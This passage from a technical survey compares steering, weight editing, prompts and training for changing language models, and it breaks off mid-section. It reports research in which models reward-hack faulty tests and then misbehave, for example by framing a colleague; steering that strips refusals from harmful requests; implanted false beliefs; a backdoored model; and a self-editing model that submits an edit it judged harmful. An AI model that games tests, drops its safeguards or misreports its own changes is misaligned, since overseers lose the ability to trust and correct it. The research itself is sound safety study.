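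The model was small and, even before the edits, had not learned what "not" and "and" mean, so a larger one might do better. But the result matters for the precision argument, whose third premise is that a small footprint is easy to foresee. A developer could have predicted the answers about other subjects almost perfectly by assuming they wouldn't change. That assumption wouldn't have helped with the woman's occupation, which the developer would have had to work out from the facts about her new school.

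The premise is therefore true of side effects in the best case, where an edit changes one fact and nothing else. It doesn't cover ripple effects, because the fewer facts an edit changes, the more of its consequences the developer has to find and edit separately. For Messi, these include his league, country of residence, teammates and coach, and the answer to any question about who plays for Inter Miami. *ChainEdit* can automate some of these edits, but only where someone has a rule for them. Each extra edit also has its own side effects, and real edits often fall short of the best case. In the tests on GPT-J, they changed nearly two thirds of the nearby facts that should have stayed the same.

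## The same change made through different interfaces

Although steering changes hidden states while the model runs and fact editing changes weights, a developer can often make exactly the same change either way. To find out which differences between methods matter, researchers have tested several methods on the same task, such as making a model refuse more harmful requests or treat a false claim as true.

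### Three equivalences

Many neural networks add a fixed list of numbers, called a bias, after multiplying by a matrix. Suppose an MLP adds Wz + b to the hidden state h, where z is the input to its second matrix W and b is the bias. Adding a steering vector αv after this layer gives

h + Wz + b + αv = h + Wz + (b + αv)

so the developer can get the same result by replacing b with b + αv, as long as the steering applies to every token. Many open models have no bias here, and the developer would have to add one. Changing W can't replace it, because Wz is zero whenever z is zero, but the steering vector isn't.

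Developers can also steer by weakening a direction that the hidden state already contains. Let u be a direction of length 1, such as one associated with refusing requests. The contribution Wz contains an amount uᵀWz of it, and removing a share α of that amount leaves

Wz − αu(uᵀWz) = (W − αuuᵀW)z

Replacing W with W − αuuᵀW therefore has the same effect. If Wz is (5, 0) and u is (0.6, 0.8), the contribution has a component of 3 along u. With α = 1, the new matrix gives (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along u.

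The hidden state is a sum of many contributions, so removing u everywhere means editing every matrix that adds to it, including the table of token vectors. When α is below 1, steering matches this weight edit exactly only if it weakens the u component of each contribution once, as the model adds it. Weakening the u component of the whole hidden state at every layer would shrink the early contributions repeatedly.

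A developer can imitate temperature by rescaling the whole matrix that produces the logits, but a much smaller edit also works. Just before it computes the logits, a model rescales the last hidden state to a standard size and multiplies each entry by a number learned in training. This step is the final normalisation. Multiplying all these numbers by c makes every logit c times as large, and since

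exp(c z_i/T) = exp(z_i/(T/c))

the effective temperature becomes T/c. With c = 2 and T = 1, the old model that placed Messi in Paris 67% of the time would do so 87% of the time, just as it would at a temperature of 0.5. One language model has even improved another by rescaling its outputs.

| While the model runs | In the weights | Numbers changed in Qwen3.5-0.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Add αv to the hidden states | Add αv to a bias | 1,024 |
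| Weaken the direction u by a share α | Replace W with W − αuuᵀW | Up to a million or more per MLP matrix |
| Divide the temperature by c | Multiply the final normalisation by c | 1,024 |

In each row, a single number sets the strength of the change, and both versions have the same footprint. "Steering" and "weight editing" describe where a developer makes a change, but not how coarse it is.

### From a steering vector to weight edits

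Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use steering vectors to decide which parts of a model to edit. The parts are attention heads, which work in parallel within a layer, and single MLP neurons. For each part, they calculate g, the cosine similarity between the layer's steering vector and the part's average output. The edit then has the sign of g and the size

λ = max(|g| − ρs, 0) / (ρ(1 − s))

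where ρ limits the amount of editing and s sets how selective it is. With ρ = 0.5 and s = 0.8, any part with g between −0.4 and 0.4 stays as it was, and a part with g = 0.45 gets an edit of size 0.5. If v is the steering vector, the change to each part's matrix is a multiple of vvᵀW. This is the same formula as for weakening a direction, except that each part has its own strength and the edit can also strengthen the direction.

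Sun and colleagues tested the method on three traits: refusing harmful requests, preferring truthful answers and reasoning more briefly. The harmful requests were jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's safety training. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B. ITI and AUSteer are steering methods that also act on selected parts of the model.

| Method | Jailbreaks refused | Accuracy on ordinary tasks |
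|---|---|---|
| No change | 50% | 36% |
| AlphaEdit, adapted from facts to refusals | 50% | 35% |
| ITI | 71% | 27% |
| AUSteer | 77% | 30% |
| Steer2Edit | 88% | 28% |

When AUSteer acted on 2,000 small parts of the attention layers instead of 100 in the MLPs, the model also refused 88% of jailbreaks, but its accuracy fell to 16%. Sun and colleagues also tested harmless requests that merely sound risky. The original model refused 60% of these and the edited one 66%. Ordinary steering that raised jailbreak refusals to 80% raised these mistaken refusals to 76%.

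The edits reduced accuracy more in a larger Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights. The edited model refused 97% of jailbreaks, but its average accuracy fell from 52% to 36%. With steering, the model refused only 79% of jailbreaks, but its accuracy was 48%.

Steer2Edit's advantage can't come from editing the weights in itself, since a developer could make the same change to each part's output while the model runs. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that each method selected its own parts to change, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the interface.

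The choice of parts matters. When Sun and colleagues edited every part instead of only selected ones, Llama 2 7B refused almost no jailbreaks and its accuracy fell to 6%. In Llama 3 8B, the unselective edit scored higher for truthfulness than the selective one, 58% against 53%, but the model got every ordinary question wrong, so truthfulness alone was a poor basis for choosing between the edits.

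*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) compares steering sycophancy in the main hidden state, the MLPs and the attention heads. According to the summary in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), steering worked only in a small subset of heads in the middle layers.

Changing only a few parts of a model doesn't suit every trait, however. Steer2Edit's best edits for refusals and truthfulness were mostly in a few attention heads, but its best edits for shorter reasoning were spread over many MLP neurons in many layers. On one set of mathematics problems, the edits for shorter reasoning cut a Qwen model's reasoning from 6,675 tokens to 4,045. A developer who wants a more concise assistant may have to make small changes to many parts of the model.

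The formula gives the edit but doesn't predict its effects. To find good settings, Sun and colleagues tried 125 combinations, discarded those that produced nonsense on 20 simple prompts, and then searched more finely around the best. For truthfulness, they settled on 0.30–0.50 for the attention heads' ρ in a Gemma model and 0.10–0.14 in Llama 3.

In 2025, Fierro and Roger proposed another way to steer a model by changing its weights. They train one copy of the model to show a trait and another to show its opposite, subtract the second copy's weights from the first's, and add a multiple of the difference to the original model's weights. This is the usual method for making a steering vector, applied to weights. It can change every weight in the model, but once the developer has the difference, they only have to choose its strength. They found that, before it began to damage the model's general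 abilities, this method often carried over to unfamiliar situations better than ordinary steering did.

### Prompts, training and steering on the same concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison. For each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, it used each method to make two Gemma models include the concept in their answers to ordinary requests. The methods that needed training data got 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without.

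A language model gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the request and fluency. Wu and colleagues combined the scores with the harmonic mean, which is 3 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Scores of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, and a zero on any of the three makes the combined score zero.

| Method | What it changes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The input | 0.89 |
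| LoReFT | Hidden states, by a trained formula | 0.74 |
| LoRA | Weights, by a small trained addition | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1 | Hidden states, by a trained vector | 0.54 |
| Averaged differences | Hidden states, by an averaged vector | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Hidden states, by the vector for one feature | 0.17 |

The last three methods all add one vector at one layer, at one adjustable strength. The trained vector still scored more than twice as high as the averaged one, so how a developer finds a vector can matter more than the decision to use one. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) make a similar point about sparse autoencoders. When they used labelled examples to choose and name the features, steering with those features came close to LoRA's score on the same benchmark.

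Changing more of the model isn't always better either. Wu and colleagues also trained all the weights of the smaller Gemma model for 20 of the concepts, and it scored slightly lower than with a prompt. Many of the 500 concepts were about particular words, which may have put averaged vectors at a disadvantage because they work better for broad traits.

The comparison measures success after tuning. For every concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths on five requests, chose the best strength and scored it on five other requests. Stronger steering always made the answers follow the request less well, but the best strength varied. They didn't check whether steering a model towards bridges made it, for example, less willing to admit uncertainty, so the scores don't show which interface has the more predictable side effects.

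### Implanting a belief

For facts, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three ways to make a Llama model with 70 billion weights accept 24 false claims. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. The methods were:

- a system prompt, the most effective of 20 that Claude had written to be convincing
- AlphaEdit, with each claim and its background split into single-sentence facts
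- training on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, in which the claim is true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages

They then checked whether the model used the claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating what bakeries spend on maintenance. Prompts and documents both worked well, while AlphaEdit mostly failed. Singh also found that facts in the prompt worked better than weight edits on RippleEdits.

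Prompts did much worse when the model was pushed to question the claim. When Slocum and colleagues told the model to reason from first principles, or had another model argue against the claim for four turns, the prompted model often gave it up. The model trained on documents usually defended the claim, unless it was blatantly false, such as a new law of gravity.

AlphaEdit was at a disadvantage in this test because it was designed for simple facts, such as which club Messi plays for, and these claims came with several paragraphs of background. Giving it more rewordings of each claim didn't consistently help.

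Training on the documents seems to work without a complicated change to the weights. Slocum and colleagues repeated the training with each change limited to rank one, the form of a single ROME edit. It worked about as well, but took ten passes through the documents instead of one. The variety of the documents had a larger effect. With the total fixed at 40,000, more varied documents made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its use of the claim in indirect ones.

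Training on documents also made the model bring up the claim where it didn't belong. A model trained on a false claim about a drug for the nerve disease ALS mentioned the drug in advice about careers in healthcare policy. Adding web pages to the training data reduced this side effect, as did starting each synthetic document with a marker that the model wasn't trained to produce, but neither eliminated it.

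Slocum and colleagues also tried to predict which claims the model would accept. The probability that the original model gave to the false answers on multiple-choice questions explained about 60% of the variation on most of their measures. They fitted this relationship to the same 24 claims, so it still needs to be tested on new ones. It also predicts only whether the model will accept a claim, not where the model will mention the claim unprompted.

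Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, combined the two interfaces. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, putting each fact in a marked part of the prompt before its documents, so that the model would treat any new fact placed there as something it already knew. The share of answers that used a new fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. Under pressure, the model still abandoned these beliefs more easily than beliefs from separate training on each fact.

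Separate training made the models worse at distinguishing real things from invented ones, such as a made-up river, a side effect that the combined method mostly avoided. Their scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

### After further training

A belief that passes every test may still have unexpected effects when the model learns something else. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a Llama model on 103 programming problems with faulty tests, which it could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. As in emergent misalignment, models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated situations, such as a simulated office where they could frame a colleague for breaking the rules.

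A prompt that called cheating acceptable during this training largely prevented the wider misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny then tried to get the same protection from 56,000 synthetic documents with a similar message. The model seemed to accept the message, even in debates and when judging its own answers. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned (scoring 0.37–0.55 in four runs) than models given neither the prompt nor the documents (0.25–0.36 in five runs).

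The two interfaces carried nearly the same message but had opposite effects, which the belief tests did not predict. Documents did work as intended when they linked cheating with certain ethical views that the model had not already connected with it. Models trained on those documents adopted the views after learning to cheat. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can add a new association predictably but have unpredictable effects when they must override an old one.

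Steering vectors can also lose their effect. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) wrote steering into the weights of five models, each with 3 to 14 billion weights. They replaced W with W − αuuᵀW to reduce refusals and with W + αuuᵀW to make brief answers briefer. Then they trained the models further, either on example answers or with a reward. The table gives averages for the five models.

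| | Harmful requests refused | Length of brief answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 108 tokens |
| After steering | 6% | 61 tokens |
| After training on examples | 61% | 69 tokens |
| After training with a reward | 7% | 59 tokens |

The two kinds of training used different data, so the table doesn't show that rewards are generally safer for steering. Only about 0.1% of the example answers, roughly 260 of 262,144, were refusals. On average, these few refusals were enough to undo more than two thirds of the effect on refusals.

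The weight edit itself remained almost intact. If E is the change made by steering and U is the change made by later training, both written as long lists of numbers, the share of the edit that training reverses is

−(U · E)/(E · E)

For example, if E is (−4, 0) and U is (0.02, 3), training has reversed only 0.5% of the edit, although U is about three-quarters as large as E. In the experiments, training never reversed more than 0.79% of the edit. The models must have recovered their old behaviour in some other way, which Glass and colleagues did not identify. They measured only the matrices they had edited, so changes to other matrices may be part of the explanation.

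The researchers had expected refusals to recover more than answer length did, because the examples contained little that opposed brevity. This was right on average, but the size of the recovery varied greatly. In the three Llama models, the brevity effect fully survived training on the examples. In SOLAR, answer length fell from 127 tokens to 72 after steering, then returned to 128 after training. If a developer had written the brevity edit into SOLAR's weights, the edit would still have been there after training, but it would no longer have made the answers shorter.

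## Language models that edit the weights of other networks

In the experiments so far, people chose the editing method, and a formula or gradient descent computed the new weights. A language model can now do both. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a report from MIT, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of other networks. They asked it in ordinary language what a network does, how to repair it, or what weights a new one should have. They call this weight-space programming.

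A language model that can set every weight in another network has the finest possible control over it. It has also learned a lot about neural networks, so it might be able to predict what a change will do. One way to judge how well it predicts is to measure how much testing it needs before an edit works.

Astra's access varied between experiments, and in some it saw only printed numbers. Honnibal (2026) objects in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* that the report's summary blurs this difference, because in the best-known experiment Astra also wrote Python programs and ran the model.

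### Astra's repair of Qwen

In that experiment, Astra had to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without using gradients. Qwen often repeats the same reasoning. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra could run the model 50 times, each time on a batch of practice problems or other texts.

In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) reconstructed the work from the published logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive and a looping version of the same reasoning. It then took the average difference between Qwen's hidden states on the two versions, which is the usual way to make a steering vector. Let u be this direction, with length 1. Astra replaced an MLP's second matrix W with W − αuuᵀW, either in every column or only in some. Glass and colleagues used the same edit against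 refusals. With α = 1, the edited columns no longer push the hidden state along u. With α = 6, a push of 0.1 towards looping becomes a push of 0.5 away from it. Astra tried several versions of the edit on layers 15 and 19.

| Edit | Accuracy on practice problems |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| A random direction | 12.5% |
| All columns edited, α = 1 | 33% |
| All columns edited, α = 2 | 43% |
| All columns edited, α = 3 | 48% |
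| 64 columns per layer, α = 6 | 55% |

The last version changed 0.016% of Qwen's weights and raised the model's score on MATH-500 from 7.9% to 48.1%. Only 33% of answers still hit the limit. The score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, rose from 21% to 62%, because loops had been spoiling those answers too.

Astra partly understood the network and partly searched for an edit that worked. According to Barry, finding u took 15 minutes, while choosing the columns and the strength took about 8 hours of trial and error. He replaced the trial and error with a linear program, a standard method for finding the best values under linear constraints. He used it to compute the smallest change that pushes looping tokens away from u and leaves productive ones nearly alone. The resulting edit, which used Astra's direction and layers, scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit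 in the same test, and changed an eighth as many weights.

Zhi Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, classify the edit as a form of activation steering in which the strength depends on the current hidden state. They also point out that Astra's prompt had mentioned looping as a possible problem. But Astra's decision to use short invented texts was a good one that was not obvious, and these texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's real answers did.

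### A coarser repair

Kundu gave the same task to Claude Opus 5.5, with a prompt that didn't mention looping. Claude raised Qwen's score on MATH-500 from 6.7% to between 51.4% and 58.1%, depending on how many test runs it had.

Claude's edits were very different from Astra's. All of them rescaled the final normalisation, which has the same effect as raising the temperature, and changed the logits of two tokens, "Wait" and the marker that ends the model's reasoning. Presumably this made Qwen less likely to start over and more likely to stop. Claude could have set each of 752 million weights separately, but its edits were equivalent to adjusting three numbers, which a developer could have done without changing the weights.

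When Kundu applied only the rescaling, Qwen's score on MATH-500 rose to 20.9–22.1%, about a third of the improvement from the full edit. The rescaling alone produced nearly all of the improvement in instruction following, where the full edit raised the score from 22.2% to 54.2%.

A developer could have roughly forecast the effect of the rescaling from tests of temperature. Before the experiment, Kundu had raised the unedited model's temperature from 0.6 to 1.0, and its score on MATH-500 rose from 7.8% to 19.6%. Switching off Qwen's long reasoning, an even coarser control, does about as well as the full edits. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites a test in which the unedited model scored 44–52% with the reasoning off.

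The Alan Turing Institute study *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that the improvement from Astra's edit shrinks sharply under different sampling settings.

### Many edits for one fault

It is hard to predict which weights an editor will change. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes three runs of the same mathematics task on Qwen3.5-0.8B. All three edits were to the same matrix in the last layer, but one changed 1,023 weights, another about 1.04 million and the third about 1.98 million.

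Edits that stop the loops can also work differently inside the model. Syed compared Astra's edit with one of his own, which changes 1,398 weights and took nine minutes of gradient descent to find. On looping text, Qwen's hidden states at layer 15 normally have a cosine similarity of 0.214 with Astra's direction u. Astra's edit lowers this to 0.065 and Syed's only to 0.206, so a developer who checked only the similarity with u would conclude that Syed's edit does nothing.

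The editors had no success with Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely loops. Astra's edits moved its score on MATH-500 from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. In Kundu's replication, Claude's edit lowered the score by 0.8 points, which could be chance. The likely explanation is that these edits can remove an obstacle to an ability the model already has but can't add an ability it lacks. If so, a developer can easily predict whether edits will help by first counting how often the model loops, although this rule is based on only two models.

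### How well can a language model read weights?

An editor that misunderstands what a network does will have trouble predicting the effects of changing it. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) tested how a model reads weights, without any editing. The model was Claude Opus 5.5, so the results don't directly show how Astra reads weights. Claude received the weights of image classifiers, about 125,000 for each, and could not run the classifiers or use other tools.

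The language model's local arithmetic was accurate. It worked out from stored statistics that one network had stopped training after about three steps. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it found that the weights separate the four outputs for vehicles from the six for animals.

But Claude seemed to take the meanings from familiar datasets. It also named CIFAR-10 as the dataset for all three networks that Ahmed had trained on pictures of fast food. It described a satellite-image network as a classifier of animal photographs, and said that a feature most active on trees favoured the output "frog".

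Ahmed then rearranged a CIFAR-10 network's outputs so that the vehicles were in different positions. Claude still grouped the right four outputs, but it assumed the standard label order, and every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong. When Ahmed shuffled the weights within each layer's arrays, which ruined the network, Claude's best guess was still CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence. Most of these tests were single runs.

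Goworek and colleagues found that language models were better at reading the weights of small networks that play simple video games. Astra and Claude each named the right game in 12 of 12 cases, but did no better than chance when the weights were shuffled. Much of the information was in the first layer, which shows where objects appear on the board. On three new games, Astra recovered the layout but mostly missed the rules.

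Astra had similar trouble with a language model that someone had deliberately poisoned during its original training to make it misbehave. It picked out the poisoned model in 10 of 10 runs, but never found what triggered the bad behaviour or described that behaviour.

Larger networks are harder for language models to read, at least without tools. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites work by Liu and Yang in which Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse on networks of 3,457 weights.

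### Edits that worked without a test run

Some repairs worked even though the editor could not run the network. Kundu gave Claude a faulty controller for MountainCar, a simulation in which a car has to swing back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. The controller always pushed right and never succeeded. Claude made a hidden unit compute tanh(1000v), where v is the car's velocity. This is close to 1 when the car moves right and −1 when it moves left, even at low speeds. The edited network then pushed the car in the direction it was already moving. In five separate attempts, the edit worked in at least 99.9% of test episodes.

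In four of the five attempts, Claude disconnected the rest of the trained network and replaced nearly everything it had learned with the textbook solution of pushing in the direction of motion. The result was easy to predict because this rule is simple and already known. An intervention can therefore be predictable even when it changes most of what a network has learned.

Writing a whole network can work in the same way. Astra wrote a network for the game Breakout in a single reply, without running it. Goworek and colleagues asked two language models to translate such a network into Python code from its weights, also without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The programs predicted the network's behaviour almost perfectly, but only 815 of its 20,486 weights were non-zero, and they encoded a strategy of tracking the ball.

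No such simple program exists for recognising handwritten digits, and Astra did much worse at it. The table gives results for different network sizes and numbers of test runs.

| Network | Weights | Editor | Test runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar, repaired | 4,547 | Claude | 0 | Success rises from 0% to 99.9–100% |
| Moon lander, repaired | 4,996 | Claude | 0 | Success rises from 0% to 68–86% |
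| Breakout, written | 20,486 | Astra | 0 | 307–550 points; 25 for a trained network |
| Digits, written | about 26,500 | Astra | 0 | 46–56% correct; 97% for a trained network |
| Car facing a ramp, repaired | 171,664 | Astra | 0 | Success rises from 0% to 100% |
| Go, written | 1.5 million | Astra | 0 | Wins 26–43% against a trained network of equal size |
| Go, written | 1.5 million | Astra | 50 | Wins 70–79% against the same network |
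| Qwen, repaired | 752 million | Astra | 10, 25, 50 | 12%, 14%, 48% on MATH-500 |
| Qwen, repaired | 752 million | Claude | 10, 25, 50 | 51%, 55%, 58% on MATH-500 |

Network size alone doesn't explain these results, since Astra repaired the car controller in one attempt but failed at the much smaller digit network. The number of test runs doesn't fully explain them either. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) points out that Astra had only one attempt at Qwen for each number of runs, so nobody knows how much a second attempt would differ.

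### What test runs add

Test runs can reveal simple mistakes. For Acrobot, a simulated arm that has to swing upwards, both of Claude's networks initially pushed the wrong way and failed in all 32 episodes of the first run. Claude corrected the sign error, and the finished networks succeeded every time.

In another of Kundu's experiments, Claude had five test runs while writing a network to play Breakout. The last run revealed a sign error. Claude corrected it but had no runs left to test the correction, which introduced a new mistake. As a result, the network never served the ball and scored 0 in all 100 games. The best version Claude had already tested would have averaged 31.7 points.

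A network that passes its tests may stop working after small changes to its weights. Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, had language models write networks of 57,000 weights for 20 unpublished games. With feedback from trial games, the best model's networks solved 56% of new levels, while Python programs by the four strongest models solved 97–100%. Adding random noise to the weights, as large as the first step of further reward training, removed most of the networks' success. Less precise arithmetic changed the decisions of 11 of 60 networks. An exact forecast of a written network's behavior can therefore fail once someone trains the network further or runs it on different hardware.

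### Two benchmarks

In the widest test of Astra so far, it solved 83% of 1,461 problems on small networks, with at most 50 runs of a network per problem (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026, *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*). Whether it solved a problem depended mainly on what determined the right answer.

| What determines the answer | All problems solved | Repairs solved |
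|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | 448 of 448 | 59 of 59 |
| Behaviour on real data that Astra didn't have | 514 of 742 | 25 of 79 |

Another 271 problems also supplied a statistical model, and Astra solved 256 of those. In the failures the researchers analysed, Astra had relied on assumptions it hadn't checked. For example, it treated a non-linear network as linear, or chose the size of a repair without measuring its effect. A newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, did much better on a sample of the hardest problems, so these limits may not last.

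Language models like Qwen belong in the harder group, because their weights come from training and their users ask questions the editor hasn't seen. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) includes such models in its 42 tasks, which cover networks of 2,000 to 7 billion weights. Its score is the share of the possible improvement that the editor achieved, minus penalties for damage to other abilities, the size of the edit and the number of test runs used. An edit that achieves 60% of the possible improvement but lowers the score on another benchmark by 10 points scores at most 0.48.

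| Task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Writing small networks | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Repairing networks | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Recognising impossible edits | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Compressing without data | 0.21 | 0.22 |

GPT-6.1 Sol skipped four of the 13 repair tasks, so its repair score isn't directly comparable with the others. All the scores are lower bounds, because runs flagged for possible rule-breaking count as zero until someone reviews them.

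The tasks on impossible edits come closest to testing prediction. The editor has to decide whether a language model has an ability that something is blocking, as with Qwen's loops, or lacks the ability, in which case the editor should refuse to make the edit. Three Claude models scored between 0.485 and 0.500 on each task, about the same as guessing. These editors currently can't tell from the weights whether a repair is possible, so a developer would have to run the model to find out.

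## Language models that edit their own weights

A language model can also write or choose a change to its own weights, called a self-edit. The model may have information about itself that an outside editor can't read from the weights, which could help it predict what an edit will do. But the editor then has the same weaknesses as the model it is editing.

The coarser way for a model to edit its own weights is to choose training data and let gradient descent compute the new weights, and the finer way is to write the new weights directly.

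### Choosing the training data

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a Qwen model with 7 billion weights write its own study notes, a method they call SEAL. The model reads a passage and notes some of its implications. A program trains a copy of the model on the passage and the notes, then asks the copy questions without showing it the passage. The notes can include ripple effects that a developer would otherwise have to list. For example, the model might read a report of Messi's move to Inter Miami and write that he now plays in another league.

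The researchers had the model write five versions of its notes on each of 50 passages, tested them all, and trained it to write more like the best ones. They did this twice. The table shows the share of questions the model answered correctly after studying one passage or 200 together.

| Training data | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passages alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
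| With the model's notes, before reward training | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| With GPT-4.1's notes | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| With the model's notes, after reward training | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Results for one passage did not reliably predict results for 200. GPT-4.1's notes were much better than the untrained model's for one passage but slightly worse for 200.

In a second experiment, a Llama model with 1 billion weights chose how to train itself on visual puzzles. For instance, it could rotate or flip the examples and set the learning rate. Reward training raised the share of choices that led to a correct answer from 20% to 72.5%, although the test had only eight puzzles, all solvable with good settings.

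After reward training, the models made these choices without trying them first, so they had learned some foresight, but only about effects that the reward measured. The reward did not measure whether a model retained earlier passages, and the Qwen model's answers about those passages gradually got worse as it was trained on new ones.

### Writing the weights directly

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let Qwen3.5 models of four sizes edit themselves to get better at mathematics. Each model started with its graded answers to 256 practice problems. It could then write Python code to read and change the weights of a copy of itself, and run that copy up to 20 times to answer problems or read its hidden states. The copy that did the reasoning kept its original weights.

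Fan and colleagues blocked the model from using gradients, so it had to work out every change itself. They also blocked edits that act like changing the temperature, such as rescaling the final normalisation, which Claude had used to repair a much smaller Qwen model.

The main tool was a paired test, in which the edited and unedited copies answer the same problems with the same random seeds. For problem i, let d_i be the share of answers that are right with the edit minus the share that are right without it. Over m problems,

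gain = Σ d_i / m

standard error = √( Σ (d_i − gain)² / (m(m − 1)) )

If the differences on four problems are 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0, the gain is 25 percentage points and the standard error is 14 points. The gain is less than two standard errors, so it could easily be luck. Testing an edit on only a handful of problems can therefore make it look helpful when it isn't.

| Model | Paired tests | Result of the session | Accuracy on new problems |
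|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0 | No edit | Unchanged |
| 4B | 17 | Withdrew all its edits | Unchanged |
| 9B | 18 | Submitted an edit | From 47.5% to 0% |
| 27B, first session | 5 | Withdrew its edit | Unchanged |
| 27B, second session | 15 | Submitted an edit | From 57.2% to 58.3% |

Nine in ten pieces of code that the 2B model wrote failed, and it described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights". The 4B model's edits broke its copy in every test, but the model kept adding edits until nearly the end.

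The 9B model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests couldn't show any loss of accuracy. It concluded that its changes "made things worse or had no effect" and submitted them anyway. The edited model produced garbled text until it ran out of tokens.

Fan and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to rewrite itself emerges with scale. But each of the smaller models had only one complete session on its own weights, so luck may explain some of the differences between models.

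The 27B model usually answered correctly when it finished, but it often ran out of tokens. To fix this, it compared its hidden states on finished and unfinished answers and changed the late layers, where they differed most. This made results worse in most tests. It then weakened the direction between the two kinds of answers by 5% at layer 8, which improved results in all three tests. The gain was 7.3 percentage points on the practice problems but only 1.1 on new problems. The practice tests used a shorter token limit and problems that the model had also used to find the edit.

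### Eight sessions with a final check

Fan and colleagues then added a check for the 27B model. Before the model could submit an edit, their program tested the edit once on 256 problems that the model could neither read nor use. The model received the result and then chose whether to submit the edit.

The model withdrew in five of eight sessions, three times because its own tests had rejected everything and twice after the check. The table shows the other three sessions, with gains in percentage points. The time-step bias is a setting in the linear-attention layers that affects how quickly their memory of earlier text fades.

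| Session | Edit | Gain in the check | Gain on 490 new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time-step bias raised by 3 in seven layers | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | One direction strongly reversed in the last layer | 6.6 | 4.0 |
| 8 | Time-step bias raised by 0.5 in all 48 linear-attention layers | 2.5 | 6.6 |

The gain in session 1 was small enough to be due to chance. The other two gains were clearly real, and fewer answers ran out of tokens in those sessions. In session 8, the share of answers that ran out fell from 33.6% to 26.1%.

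The best edit was also the simplest to describe. The model added the same number to one setting in every linear-attention layer, though it could have changed any of billions of weights separately. A developer could test such a control at several strengths, in line with the measurement argument. The need for testing was clear in the sessions, where a larger change to the same setting in fewer layers achieved almost nothing.

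The check gave the edits from sessions 1 and 8 the same score, although one turned out to be far more useful. The check limited each answer to 4,096 tokens, while the final test allowed 16,384, which may explain part of the difference.

Fan and colleagues also report that accuracy rose steadily over the eight sessions. This doesn't show that the edits build on each other, because every session started from the original weights and each submitted edit replaced the previous one. If sessions 1 and 8 had been swapped, accuracy would have started at 63.8% and ended at 57.8%.

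### Repairing a damaged copy

In another experiment, Fan and colleagues replaced eight rows of one MLP matrix in a copy of the 27B model with large random numbers. The damaged copy solved none of the test problems. The researchers told the undamaged model only that some values in the copy were corrupt, and asked it to repair them.

The model compared the largest weight in each matrix with the median. In the damaged matrix, the largest was 1,397 times the median, and in the others it was at most 162 times. The model correctly identified the damaged matrix, then limited every weight in it to 15 times the median. It also did this to 19 other matrices because it wrongly concluded that the damage was widespread.

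| Copy | Share of 200 new problems solved |
|---|---|
| Undamaged | 58.5% |
| Damaged, with only the named matrix repaired | 55.0% |
| Damaged, with all 20 changes | 33.0% |
| Damaged, with only the other 19 changes | 0.5% |
| Damaged | 0% |

The 19 unnecessary changes lowered the score by 22 percentage points. The model missed this side effect because it compared its repair only with the damaged copy. That copy solved no problems, so it had no correct answers to lose, and the test showed only improvement. The model could find the fault but could not predict what the rest of its repair would do.

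The smaller models did not find the fault. The 9B model's code printed a spread for the damaged matrix that was about eight times as large as any other, but the model didn't comment on it.

### Selecting the best of eight edits

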